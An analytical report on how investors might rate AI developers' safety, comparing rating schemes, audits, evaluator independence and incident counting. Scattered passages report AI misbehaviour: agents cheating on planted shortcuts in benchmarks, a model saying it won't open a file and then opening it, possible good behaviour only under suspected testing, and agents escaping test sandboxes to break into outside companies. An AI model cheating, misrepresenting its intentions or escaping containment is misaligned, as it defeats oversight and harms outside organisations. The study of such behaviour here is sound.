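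Some developers may have had more practice, which is harder to rule out. Gray Swan (2026) advertises that developers use its tests to check models before release. A developer that fixes whatever those tests reveal may do better in the public tracker than one that relies on other tests. Some of that improvement would be real, but it might not extend to dangers that Gray Swan doesn't test for.

A low attack success rate can also make a model seem safer than it is. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, attempts to break models' safeguards succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts against the most resistant model for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and about 25 against the least resistant. A determined attacker could make 1,000 attempts unless the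 developer noticed and closed the account.

### How much the test affects the score

Another test of cheating gives much higher figures. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult tasks in ten categories and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. In one task, the agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and the photo's metadata points to a file with the answer. The agent has cheated if it tries to open the file, but not if it only finds the clue.

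Three models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Cheating in Gray Swan's test | Cheating in CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 does best by far in both tests. The other two swap ranks, so an investor who wanted to set a maximum acceptable rate of cheating would have to specify the test. OpenAI's results are harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored about 47% in CheatBench, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.8% in Gray Swan's test two months later. OpenAI may have greatly reduced cheating, or Gray Swan's scenarios may be less likely to elicit it.

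Results within CheatBench also depend on the choice of tasks. A rater who tested only software engineering would have given OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a perfect score because it never cheated on those tasks, but it cheated on every creative-writing task and averaged 72% overall.

The software that runs the agent can matter even more. Phan and colleagues tested six models with both their developers' agent software and a general-purpose alternative. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest cheating rate of the six with Meta's software (41.6%) and the highest with the alternative (96.6%). Meta's customers may care mainly about the lower figure, but a business that builds its own agent on the model has reason to worry about the higher one.

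Small changes in wording also affect the results. When the researchers changed one sentence in a chess task to ask for a demonstration of ability against other players instead of a win over the best chess programs, cheating fell sharply. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a similar problem with older models. When testers gave a harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, OpenAI's o4-mini chose it in 59.3% of cases instead of 15.8%, although the testers had told the model what the tool did. Putting models under pressure raised the average rate of harmful choices from 18.6% to 46.9%.

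Models may also behave better when they suspect someone is testing them. Phan and colleagues looked for this effect and found that agents cheated no less often in runs where they expressed suspicion. This is mildly reassuring about CheatBench, but an agent could suspect a test without saying so. What agents write also isn't a reliable guide to what they do. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step.

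A model can also do well because it isn't capable enough to cheat. OpenAI's older GPT-5 found fewer of the planted clues than newer models, and used fewer of those it found. A rater who compared models without considering their abilities might reward a developer for having a less capable model. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

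### From a model's score to a company's

Developers use safeguards outside the model to help prevent harm. They filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious accounts and limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. A test of the model alone therefore underrates a company that does these things well.

OpenAI and Anthropic had this problem in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They gave each other special access with relaxed filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, and both said the results didn't accurately reflect how their commercial products behave. Anthropic also admitted that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

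Investors need test results for the model on its own as well as for the finished product, because a model can also cause harm during internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test for which OpenAI had removed their guardrails, so filters for customers would have made no difference.

A rater would also have to decide which of a company's models to count. In Gray Swan's runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated 8.0% of the time, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google could look fairly good or very bad depending on whether the rater used its newest model, its worst model or an average. Weighting each model by how much people use it would make the most sense, but developers don't usually publish usage figures in enough detail. Even this weighting would leave out models that a company uses only internally.

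### Audits of the whole company

An auditor could check things that model tests can't, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or how well it protects its model weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

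The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at internal models as well as released ones. Depending on the audit, they could examine a model's inner workings, training records and board papers, and interview staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

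The authors distinguish four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how confident an outsider can be in the conclusions:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The authors recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company. The authors want the leading developers to reach it soon.
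- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The audit levels matter for a rating because a deeper audit will probably uncover more problems. Suppose an auditor working at AAL-1 confirms 19 of developer A's 20 safety claims, while another working at AAL-2 confirms 15 of developer B's 20. A looks better, but A's auditor may have taken the company's word on the kinds of claims that B's auditor checked and found to be false. Investors would therefore need to see the audit level next to the result. If the rater gave points just for hiring an auditor, it would be adding another indicator of policy rather than measuring results.

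The conclusions of an AI company audit can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They suggest periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, investigations after a new release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of fast-changing systems. An annual rating would suit only the periodic reviews.

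Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Their case is still fairly strong, because investors already rely on auditors to check financial accounts they can't inspect themselves.

### Who pays evaluators, and what they may publish

If a developer pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want other ways of paying for audits, but nobody has settled on one.

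Charitable funding makes evaluators less dependent on developers as customers, but the money can still come from people with a stake in those developers. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were personal donations without conditions, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. It had done no paid evaluations and refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but an investor might still wonder how a very critical report on Anthropic would affect the next year's donations.

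METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, has faced sharper accusations. The writer Kevin Bass claimed in September 2026 that its funding could be traced to philanthropies funded partly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which didn't verify the claim. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all the shares and he doesn't personally benefit from them. METR says it refuses money from AI developers, although they let it use their models for free in tests.

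Even if Bass is right about the money, he would still have to show that it affected METR's findings. Other donors have no obvious stake in them. For example, RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with METR on evaluating frontier models, gets most of its support from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme at TED.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set common rules through AEF-1, a standard that requires members to publish a policy on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard still allows people to evaluate a company that recently employed them or has offered them a job. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it can't stop evaluators from worrying that a bad report will lose them access next time.

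The worry about access is probably the hardest to fix with a conflict-of-interest policy, because it affects even an evaluator with no financial ties. Stricter rules on past employment would also shrink the pool of qualified evaluators, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A legal right of access would help more, because the developer couldn't withdraw it after a bad report.

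According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluators' work, and evaluators usually get access to confidential information through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's answers to the AI Safety Index survey fit this description, since its testers usually need approval to publish before a release. The proposal would let companies and auditors publish shortened or redacted reports and give the full version to the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator. Ordinary shareholders would see only the public version, so what they learn would depend heavily on the rules about what a company may remove.

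Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, check safety practices and report incidents. They might notice things that a visiting auditor wouldn't. But *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will lead to meaningful oversight. The approach would be more convincing if the evaluators could publish without the company's consent and the company couldn't remove them for doing so.

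### What developers do with the findings

Evaluations make models safer only if someone acts on them, and there is little public evidence that developers do. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers counted 1,120 findings and judged 211 to be possible safety hazards under developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

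For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response by the company. A response counted only if the company described a measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and said that it was responding to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

Developers may have ignored fewer than 86% of the problems, since a company could fix a weakness quietly or without crediting the people who found it. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favours formal rules for responding to findings.

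A rating could use the share of serious problems found by outside evaluators that a developer has demonstrably fixed. If one developer fixed 15 of 20 such problems and another fixed 1 of 4, the first would score 75% and the second 25%, even though evaluators had found more problems at the first. Developers would then have a reason to let evaluators in and respond to their findings. To stop developers from fixing only the easy problems, evaluators would have to judge how serious each one was and retest after the repair.

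### The incidents of summer 2026

Incidents are the most direct evidence of results. Soon after Anthropic and OpenAI received the two highest grades in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, a C+ and a C, both disclosed serious incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face and other companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Anthropic found that several of its models had broken into three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off.

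The incidents aren't good evidence that the index ranked companies in the wrong order. A fair comparison would need equally good information about the other seven companies. The escapes also happened in tests, which safety ratings encourage developers to run. A developer that never tests whether its agents can hack won't have this kind of escape, though its customers may later discover that they can.

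Both companies were slow to detect their incidents, a weakness that a grade for policies could easily miss. OpenAI's models were on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic discovered its own cases, the earliest from April, only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look back.

Some sceptics blame such incidents on poor programming or bad security rather than on dangerous AI. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers on technology and the environment say they see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, though they still consider the technology risky. This dispute matters much less for a rating than for forecasts of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company because its developer had secured the test environment badly, the developer's safety practices still failed.

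### Why counts of incidents mislead

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on how many tests a company runs, how many incidents it detects and how many it discloses. In this hypothetical example, the careless developer's agents misbehave five times as often as the careful developer's:

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
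| Unauthorised actions per 100,000 runs | 1 | 5 |
| Unauthorised actions | 10 | 5 |
| Share detected | 80% | 40% |
| Share of detected actions disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents the public knows about | 8 | 1 |

The careful developer looks eight times worse on the raw count. Dividing by the number of runs helps, but not enough, because the public would then see 0.8 incidents per 100,000 runs at the careful developer and 1 at the careless one, which is almost the same. A rater would also need to know what share of incidents each company detects, which is difficult because nobody has a list of the incidents a company missed. Auditors could estimate this share by staging fake incidents and counting how many the company's monitoring catches.

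Differences in disclosure may be just as large. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that independent researchers found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about but didn't disclose. OpenAI didn't respond to NPR's request for comment. A rating that deducted a point for every disclosed incident would give companies another reason not to disclose incidents, or to look for them less carefully. A better rating would penalise an incident much more when outsiders discover it than when the company reports it promptly. Mandatory reporting would also help, if regulators could check the reports.

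### Catastrophes that haven't happened

Investors worry most about disasters that no company has yet had. Suppose one developer has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first is 30 times as dangerous, but it has an 86% chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 99.5% for the second. Both will most likely have clean records, so they would get the same score on a count of catastrophes.

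A clean record is very weak evidence of safety by itself. A developer with a 45% chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding one for five years, so five clean years wouldn't quite rule out a risk that high at the common 95% confidence level. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% at the same level would take about 3,000 clean years. Developers also change their models so often that last year's record may be a poor guide to the next model's safety.

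Raters could instead look at near misses, which are more common, but they would have to judge how close each came to disaster. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, NPR reports. The *Breakthrough Journal* writers distrust precise-looking claims about catastrophic risk, and would presumably give the attack a much lower figure. A rater could avoid some of this disagreement by scoring facts an investigator can establish: how long the agents were loose, how many outside systems they entered, and whether the developer noticed before the victim did.

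## What the schemes reward: weights, participation and self-reporting compared

Because AI developers' results are hard to measure, most schemes mainly score what companies publish. The table compares the main schemes on the choices that affect a company's score and lists who pays, where that is clear.

| Scheme | Who runs it and who pays | Evidence | If a company doesn't answer | Check on its claims | Policies and results |
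|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRESB | Investor-founded body; investors and managers pay | Questionnaire and building data | Missing data earns nothing; absent funds get no score | Software and reviewers; extra points for outside data review | About 12% for direct results |
| CDP | Non-profit; companies pay a fee | Questionnaire | No grade | None under the 2024 rules | Mostly disclosure and plans |
| Transition Pathway Initiative | Asset owners, with London School of Economics researchers | Published documents | Scored anyway | No audit | Separate results for management and emissions |
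| World Benchmarking Alliance's AI indicator | Non-profit | Public documents | Missing items earn zero | Checks documents, not conduct | All policy |
| Sustainalytics' ESG Risk Rating | Morningstar; clients buy the ratings | Public information | Scored anyway | No audit | Mostly policies, with deductions for incidents |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | Public evidence and a survey | Graded from public evidence | None | About 66% policy, 20% disclosure and 13% results, if indicators count equally |
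| SaferAI's framework scores | Non-profit | Text of safety frameworks | No framework, no score | Checks documents, not conduct | All policy |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, which pays for the public tests | Tests of models | No answer needed | Gray Swan runs the tests itself | All results |

A scheme's headings can be misleading about the last column. GRESB classes 89% of its performance part as environmental, yet only about 12 of that part's 70 points depend directly on environmental results. An investor has to go through the indicators to find this out.

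The choice of evidence can also reverse the order of two companies. Stelling and colleagues, who scored only the text of safety frameworks, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project, which covered much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta's one-point lead means little, but investors who saw only the framework scores would think the two companies were about equal.

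### How much results have to count

Suppose a rater gives developer A 90 out of 100 for its policies and 40 for its outcomes. Developer B gets 50 for policies and 80 for outcomes. Their total scores depend entirely on the weights:

| Weight on policies | Weight on outcomes | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 75 | 59 |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 65 |
| 30% | 70% | 55 | 71 |

A and B tie at 50% because A's lead on policies equals B's lead on outcomes. Weights matter only when companies do well on some things and badly on others. If A led on both policies and outcomes, it would come first whatever the weights. The example is therefore consistent with the finding by Berg and his colleagues that weights explained only 6% of the disagreement between the ESG ratings they studied.

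The weights also affect how a company spends money to improve its score. Suppose an extra policy point costs company A $1 million, for lawyers and a few new committees, while an extra outcome point costs $4 million in engineering and testing. At equal weights, spending $4 million on policies adds 2 points to A's total, while spending it on outcomes adds 0.5, so a company that only wanted a higher score would choose policies. When outcomes count for 80%, both choices add 0.8 points, so such a company would choose outcomes only if their weight were higher than that.

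More generally, if an outcome point takes *k* times as many resources to earn as a policy point, the weight on outcomes has to exceed *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% if both take the same resources and 90% if an outcome point takes nine times as many.

No scheme that combines policies and outcomes in one score gives outcomes close to 80% of the weight. Results make up 12% of GRESB's score, so a manager who wants points would choose better results only if they cost less than about 14% as much per point as everything else. For the AI Safety Index, which gives outcomes 13%, the limit is about 15%. Even GRESB's long-term target of 50–75% would raise the limit only to between one and three times the cost of everything else.

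The calculation ignores the cap on policy points. A already has 90 of its 100, so after ten more it can raise its score only by improving outcomes. This has started to happen at GRESB, where Unite Group, for example, had almost full marks for management. AI developers are much further from the limit. The best safety framework in Stelling and colleagues' study got only about a third of the points, so most developers could keep raising that score for years by writing better documents.

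A rater can remove points that are easy to earn from the score. GRESB proposes to do this in 2028 by making 17 basic management practices conditions for a star rating. Van Thiel and Desai propose that managers report on these practices only every three years and confirm in between that nothing has changed. They would also drop the remaining points for carrying out efficiency measures, because measures that work should show up in the energy figures. For a fund with 50 buildings, that change alone would remove about 1,200 entries from the questionnaire.

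AI raters will soon have a good reason to give points only for safety practices that go beyond the law. California and New York have passed laws that cover large developers' safety practices, and the Future of Life Institute already gives its reviewers a summary of these laws for each domain. Once the law requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, having one will no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A rater could instead make publishing a framework a condition for being ranked.

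### Who gains from silence

A company's score can also depend on questions it never answers. Suppose a questionnaire has five equal questions. A company gets full marks on three and skips the other two, for which honest answers would have earned 50% and 0%. If it had answered everything, it would have scored 70. Its actual result depends on the non-response rule:

| Rule | Result | Who gains from silence |
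|---|---|---|
| Blanks count as zero | 60 | Nobody gains points, though a company may prefer a zero to an embarrassing public answer |
| Blanks are left out | 100 | Companies whose missing answers are worse than the rest |
| Companies must answer 80% to get a rank | No rank | Companies that would have ranked near the bottom |

Leaving blanks out is the worst of the three, because this company gains 30 points by hiding its weaknesses. It can also rank above a competitor that answered all five questions and scored 90.

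The 80% rule only partly prevents this. The company could answer the question on which it would get 50% and leave only the worst one blank, which would bring it to 80% answered and earn it a rank. If the rater excludes the blank from the score, the company gets 87.5. If the blank counts as zero, it gets 70, the same as if it had answered honestly. A rater that sets a participation threshold therefore still needs a sensible rule for scoring the remaining blanks.

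When a company doesn't answer their questions, many schemes score it from public documents, though these can make a company that keeps its problems private look better than it is. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. The small credit it gives for answering its survey may not be enough to increase participation. Five companies answered for the December 2025 edition, which the institute called "a win for transparency". Five also answered in 2026, when the institute graded nine companies instead of eight.

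Participation rules can matter more than any single question in a rating. GRESB and CDP let companies opt out of being compared, including those with the most to hide. The World Benchmarking Alliance and the AI Safety Index don't allow this, which makes them considerably more useful to investors who want to find the worst companies.

Investors could remove much of the benefit of silence by assuming the worst about any company that doesn't answer. A company with mediocre practices would then answer to distinguish itself from the worst ones, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. For this to work, investors have to know who was asked, and companies need a way to prove that their answers are true. The assumption would also be unfair to a company that keeps its security arrangements secret for good reasons.

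A strict rule on blanks can also tempt companies to lie. Suppose a company deserves 80 points and could get 100 by falsely claiming that outsiders test its models. Even if the rater cuts the company's score to zero when it catches the lie, lying raises the score on average unless the rater catches at least one false answer in five. If nobody checks the answers, scoring blanks as zero puts an honest company that leaves a question blank below a dishonest one that fills it in.

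### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in setting pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of what workers produce and the workers respond strongly to bonuses. Applied to an ordinary job, their argument has five premises:

- The employer wants several things from the worker. For instance, a school wants its teachers to teach arithmetic and also to make pupils curious.
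- The employer can measure some of these things much better than others. Test scores show whether pupils can do arithmetic but not whether they are curious.
- The worker has limited time and attention, so effort spent on one task makes it harder to do the other.
- The worker puts more effort into whatever earns a bonus.
- Without any bonus, the worker would still do a reasonable amount of both.

If all five hold, a bonus for the measured task takes effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer should therefore pay a smaller bonus than the measured work seems to deserve, and sometimes none at all.

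A simplified version of their model shows how much smaller the bonus should be. Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth *v* to the employer and displaces *d* units of unmeasured work, each worth *u*. The best bonus is then *v* − *du*. If *v* is 10, *d* is 0.5 and *u* is 12, the best bonus is 4 instead of 10. If *u* is 20, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed wage even though it can measure the measured work perfectly. In the full model, the employer should reduce the bonus further when the measure is noisy, because the bonus then makes the worker's pay depend on luck.

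In a safety rating, the investor takes the role of the employer, the developer takes the role of the worker, and points serve as the bonus. The first two premises hold fairly clearly. Investors who fear a catastrophe want both good policies and careful day-to-day work, and outsiders can see the policies much more easily. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also says its index may undervalue safety culture.

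Whether the tasks compete, as the third premise assumes, depends on the indicator. A safety team that spends a month polishing its framework has a month less for testing. But some scored work helps with unscored work. A developer that installs good monitoring to report incidents will also find problems it would otherwise have missed. In the model, *d* is then negative and the best bonus is higher than *v*. With *v* at 10, *u* at 12 and *d* at −0.25, the best bonus is 13. So a rater should ask whether the work each indicator encourages makes the rest of the company's safety work easier or harder.

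The fourth premise is weaker for AI than for property. The Future of Life Institute (2026) designed its index to put pressure on companies through their reputations, because competition may reward profits over safety. So far, there is little evidence that developers change much to improve their grades. If developers don't respond to a rating, it does little good, but badly chosen weights also do little harm.

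Property managers do respond, partly because some of their loans depend on GRESB results. According to van Thiel and Desai, GRESB's members have complained that even small rule changes can now move scores disproportionately. As a result, investors and managers spend time discussing how the scoring works instead of long-term risks and results, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. This suggests that investors should get an AI rating's weights right before they tie large amounts of money to it.

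Developers have reasons to work on safety besides ratings, including customers, lawsuits and employees who care about it. Those reasons are probably much weaker for harms that fall mainly on people outside the company. A rater therefore can't leave these harms unscored and rely on goodwill, as a school might leave encouraging curiosity out of a teacher's bonus and trust the teacher to do it anyway.

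The argument often used against rewarding paperwork applies just as much to outcomes that are easy to measure. If a rater gave 80% of its points to a few model tests, developers would concentrate on those tests and might neglect dangers that the tests don't cover. The Future of Life Institute treats its own test results as a minimum, since they don't capture harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm or power becoming concentrated in a few companies. Some respondents to GRESB's consultation worried similarly about reducing complex social topics to a single number.

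Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that reducing the rewards for competing tasks can encourage work that nobody can measure. This is another argument for taking basic policies out of the score, because a developer that can no longer earn points by adding another committee has one less reason to take people off its security team.

### The case for scoring policies

Policies deserve some points because investors can check them before anyone gets hurt. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. AI developers may not be able to do this if an accident is global or irreversible. Outcome data on engineered pandemics will come too late for investors to use, but they can read a company's framework today and see whether it has a plan.

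Policies also give investors something to enforce. A shareholder can ask a company to appoint an executive risk officer and see a year later whether it has done so. That request would apply to most developers, since the median score on this criterion in Stelling and colleagues' study was 0%. A shareholder who asked the company to halve the chance of a catastrophe would have no way to check whether it had. Investors can also compare policies across developers, and when one developer commits to a measure, its competitors find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical.

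Van Thiel and Desai also argue that policies help investors interpret results. A building may use less energy because its manager planned well or because half the tenants moved out. If the manager also has a strategy, targets and someone in charge, the improvement is more likely to be intentional and to last. Several respondents to the consultation warned GRESB against relying too much on results that only describe the past. This warning applies even more to AI because developers replace their models so often.

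These arguments only work if outsiders can hold a company to its policy, and with many current policies they can't. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may currently be more useful to companies working out how to manage risks than to outsiders who want to hold those companies to account. They also acknowledge that public scores could encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

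A rater could give points only for promises with a date or number, a responsible person and evidence that outsiders will be able to see. This would leave fewer but better policy indicators.

How much policies should count also depends on the harm. Privacy breaches and chatbot failures happen often enough for investors to judge companies largely by results. For catastrophes that have never happened, investors will have to rely mostly on policies and audits, even though developers can more easily score well on these without becoming safer.

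### Separate scores

The simplest remedy is to publish the policy score and the outcome score side by side. Investors would see 90 and 40 for A, and 50 and 80 for B, and could decide which company they preferred. The Transition Pathway Initiative already does this for climate, and GRESB's planned rating on energy and carbon would do so in part.

A rater that already scores each indicator can produce separate scores with little extra work. The AI Safety Index would need a bigger change, because its reviewers give one grade per domain and most domains include both policies and disclosures or outcomes. The institute would have to ask reviewers for two grades in each domain or sort the indicators into new groups.

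Separate scores are mainly a problem for users who need one number. A bank that links a loan's interest rate to a score has to choose which one to use, and the borrower will argue for the higher one. Raters can reduce this problem by publishing a combined score that is hard to raise with policies alone. Multiplying the two scores, for example, gives 36% for A and 40% for B. Under this method, A would gain far more from a better outcome score than from its last ten policy points. Alaga and colleagues suggested multiplying for a similar reason, but no major scheme appears to do it.

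### Validation

Independent checks of a company's answers prevent it from raising its score simply by making claims. GRESB already gives points for outside review of energy and emissions data, and its proposal for 2028 would more than double them. Van Thiel and Desai rejected a larger increase because it might be out of proportion to what reviews cost. Points for results would grow even faster, so the ratio of review points to results points would fall from 0.46 to 0.29.

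This approach still scores validation as a separate item, so a manager with unreviewed data loses a few points but keeps all the points earned with that data. A stricter rater could count unreviewed results at half their value. B's 80 for outcomes would then become 40 until someone checked the results, which would give B good reason to pay for a review. GRESB may be moving in this direction, since IREM reports that GRESB's 2028 rules build data quality into the scoring.

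Validation would cost much more for AI than for property. A reviewer can compare a landlord's figures with energy bills, but an AI auditor needs technical experts and access to confidential systems. Large developers could easily pay for this, but a small company that couldn't might fall behind. On some of Stelling and colleagues' criteria, a company can get full marks by promising robust outside evaluation, even without an equally strong internal process.

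### Penalties for withdrawn promises

At present a developer can earn credit for a promise and drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a promise to halt development is worth 3 points a year, and a developer withdraws it after two years. The developer scored 3 extra points in each of those years, and afterwards it scores no worse than a competitor that never made the promise. If the rater deducted 3 points in each of the next two years, the developer would have gained nothing overall.

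None of the main AI schemes appears to have such a penalty. Stelling and colleagues lower a company's score when it weakens its framework, but only by removing the credit for the old wording. The Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, but attaches no points to the request.

The penalty might discourage companies from making promises at all. The risk is modest in this example, because a developer that sees a 40% chance of having to withdraw a promise can still expect to gain points by making it. But the developer also has to consider how hard the promise would be to keep, and the penalty might lead it to choose vaguer wording. The penalty could also discourage a company from dropping a policy that has turned out to be wrong. The rater would need to exempt changes that replace one safeguard with an equally strong one, and someone would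 have to judge which changes qualify.

Raters can reliably identify withdrawn promises only if they keep their own criteria stable. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed for this reason. GRESB's staff propose making major rule changes only every three years and, in 2028, also showing managers how the same data would have scored under the old rules. An AI rater could do the same, so that investors can tell whether a company's practices or the rating's rules have changed.

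### Caps after serious incidents

Averaging can mask a serious failure in one domain. If a company with a B in all six domains of the AI Safety Index dropped to an F in Current Harms, it would still score 2.5, or a C+, the same grade as the current leader. A cap would prevent this by limiting the score of any company that has recently had a serious incident, however good its policies are.

None of the AI schemes described here automatically caps a company's overall score. Sustainalytics' incident ratings have an effect similar to a cap when sustainable funds exclude companies with severe controversies, but the funds make that decision, and the company's other ratings can stay high.

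The greatest drawback of a cap, which it shares with any deduction for incidents, is that it gives companies more reason to hide them. Suppose a developer with 85 points has a serious incident that outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering, and the rater caps the score of any company known to have had such an incident at 60. The developer would lose 25 points by reporting the incident but an average of 7.5 by hiding it, so if it cared only about its score, it would hide it.

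The rater can change this by making the cap depend on who reveals the incident. Suppose the cap is 75 for a developer that reports promptly and 40 for one that outsiders expose. Reporting then lowers the developer's score by 10 points, while hiding the incident lowers it by 13.5 on average, so the developer does better by reporting. But if outsiders had only a 20% chance of discovering the incident, hiding it would lower the score by only 9 points on average, and the developer would do better by keeping quiet.
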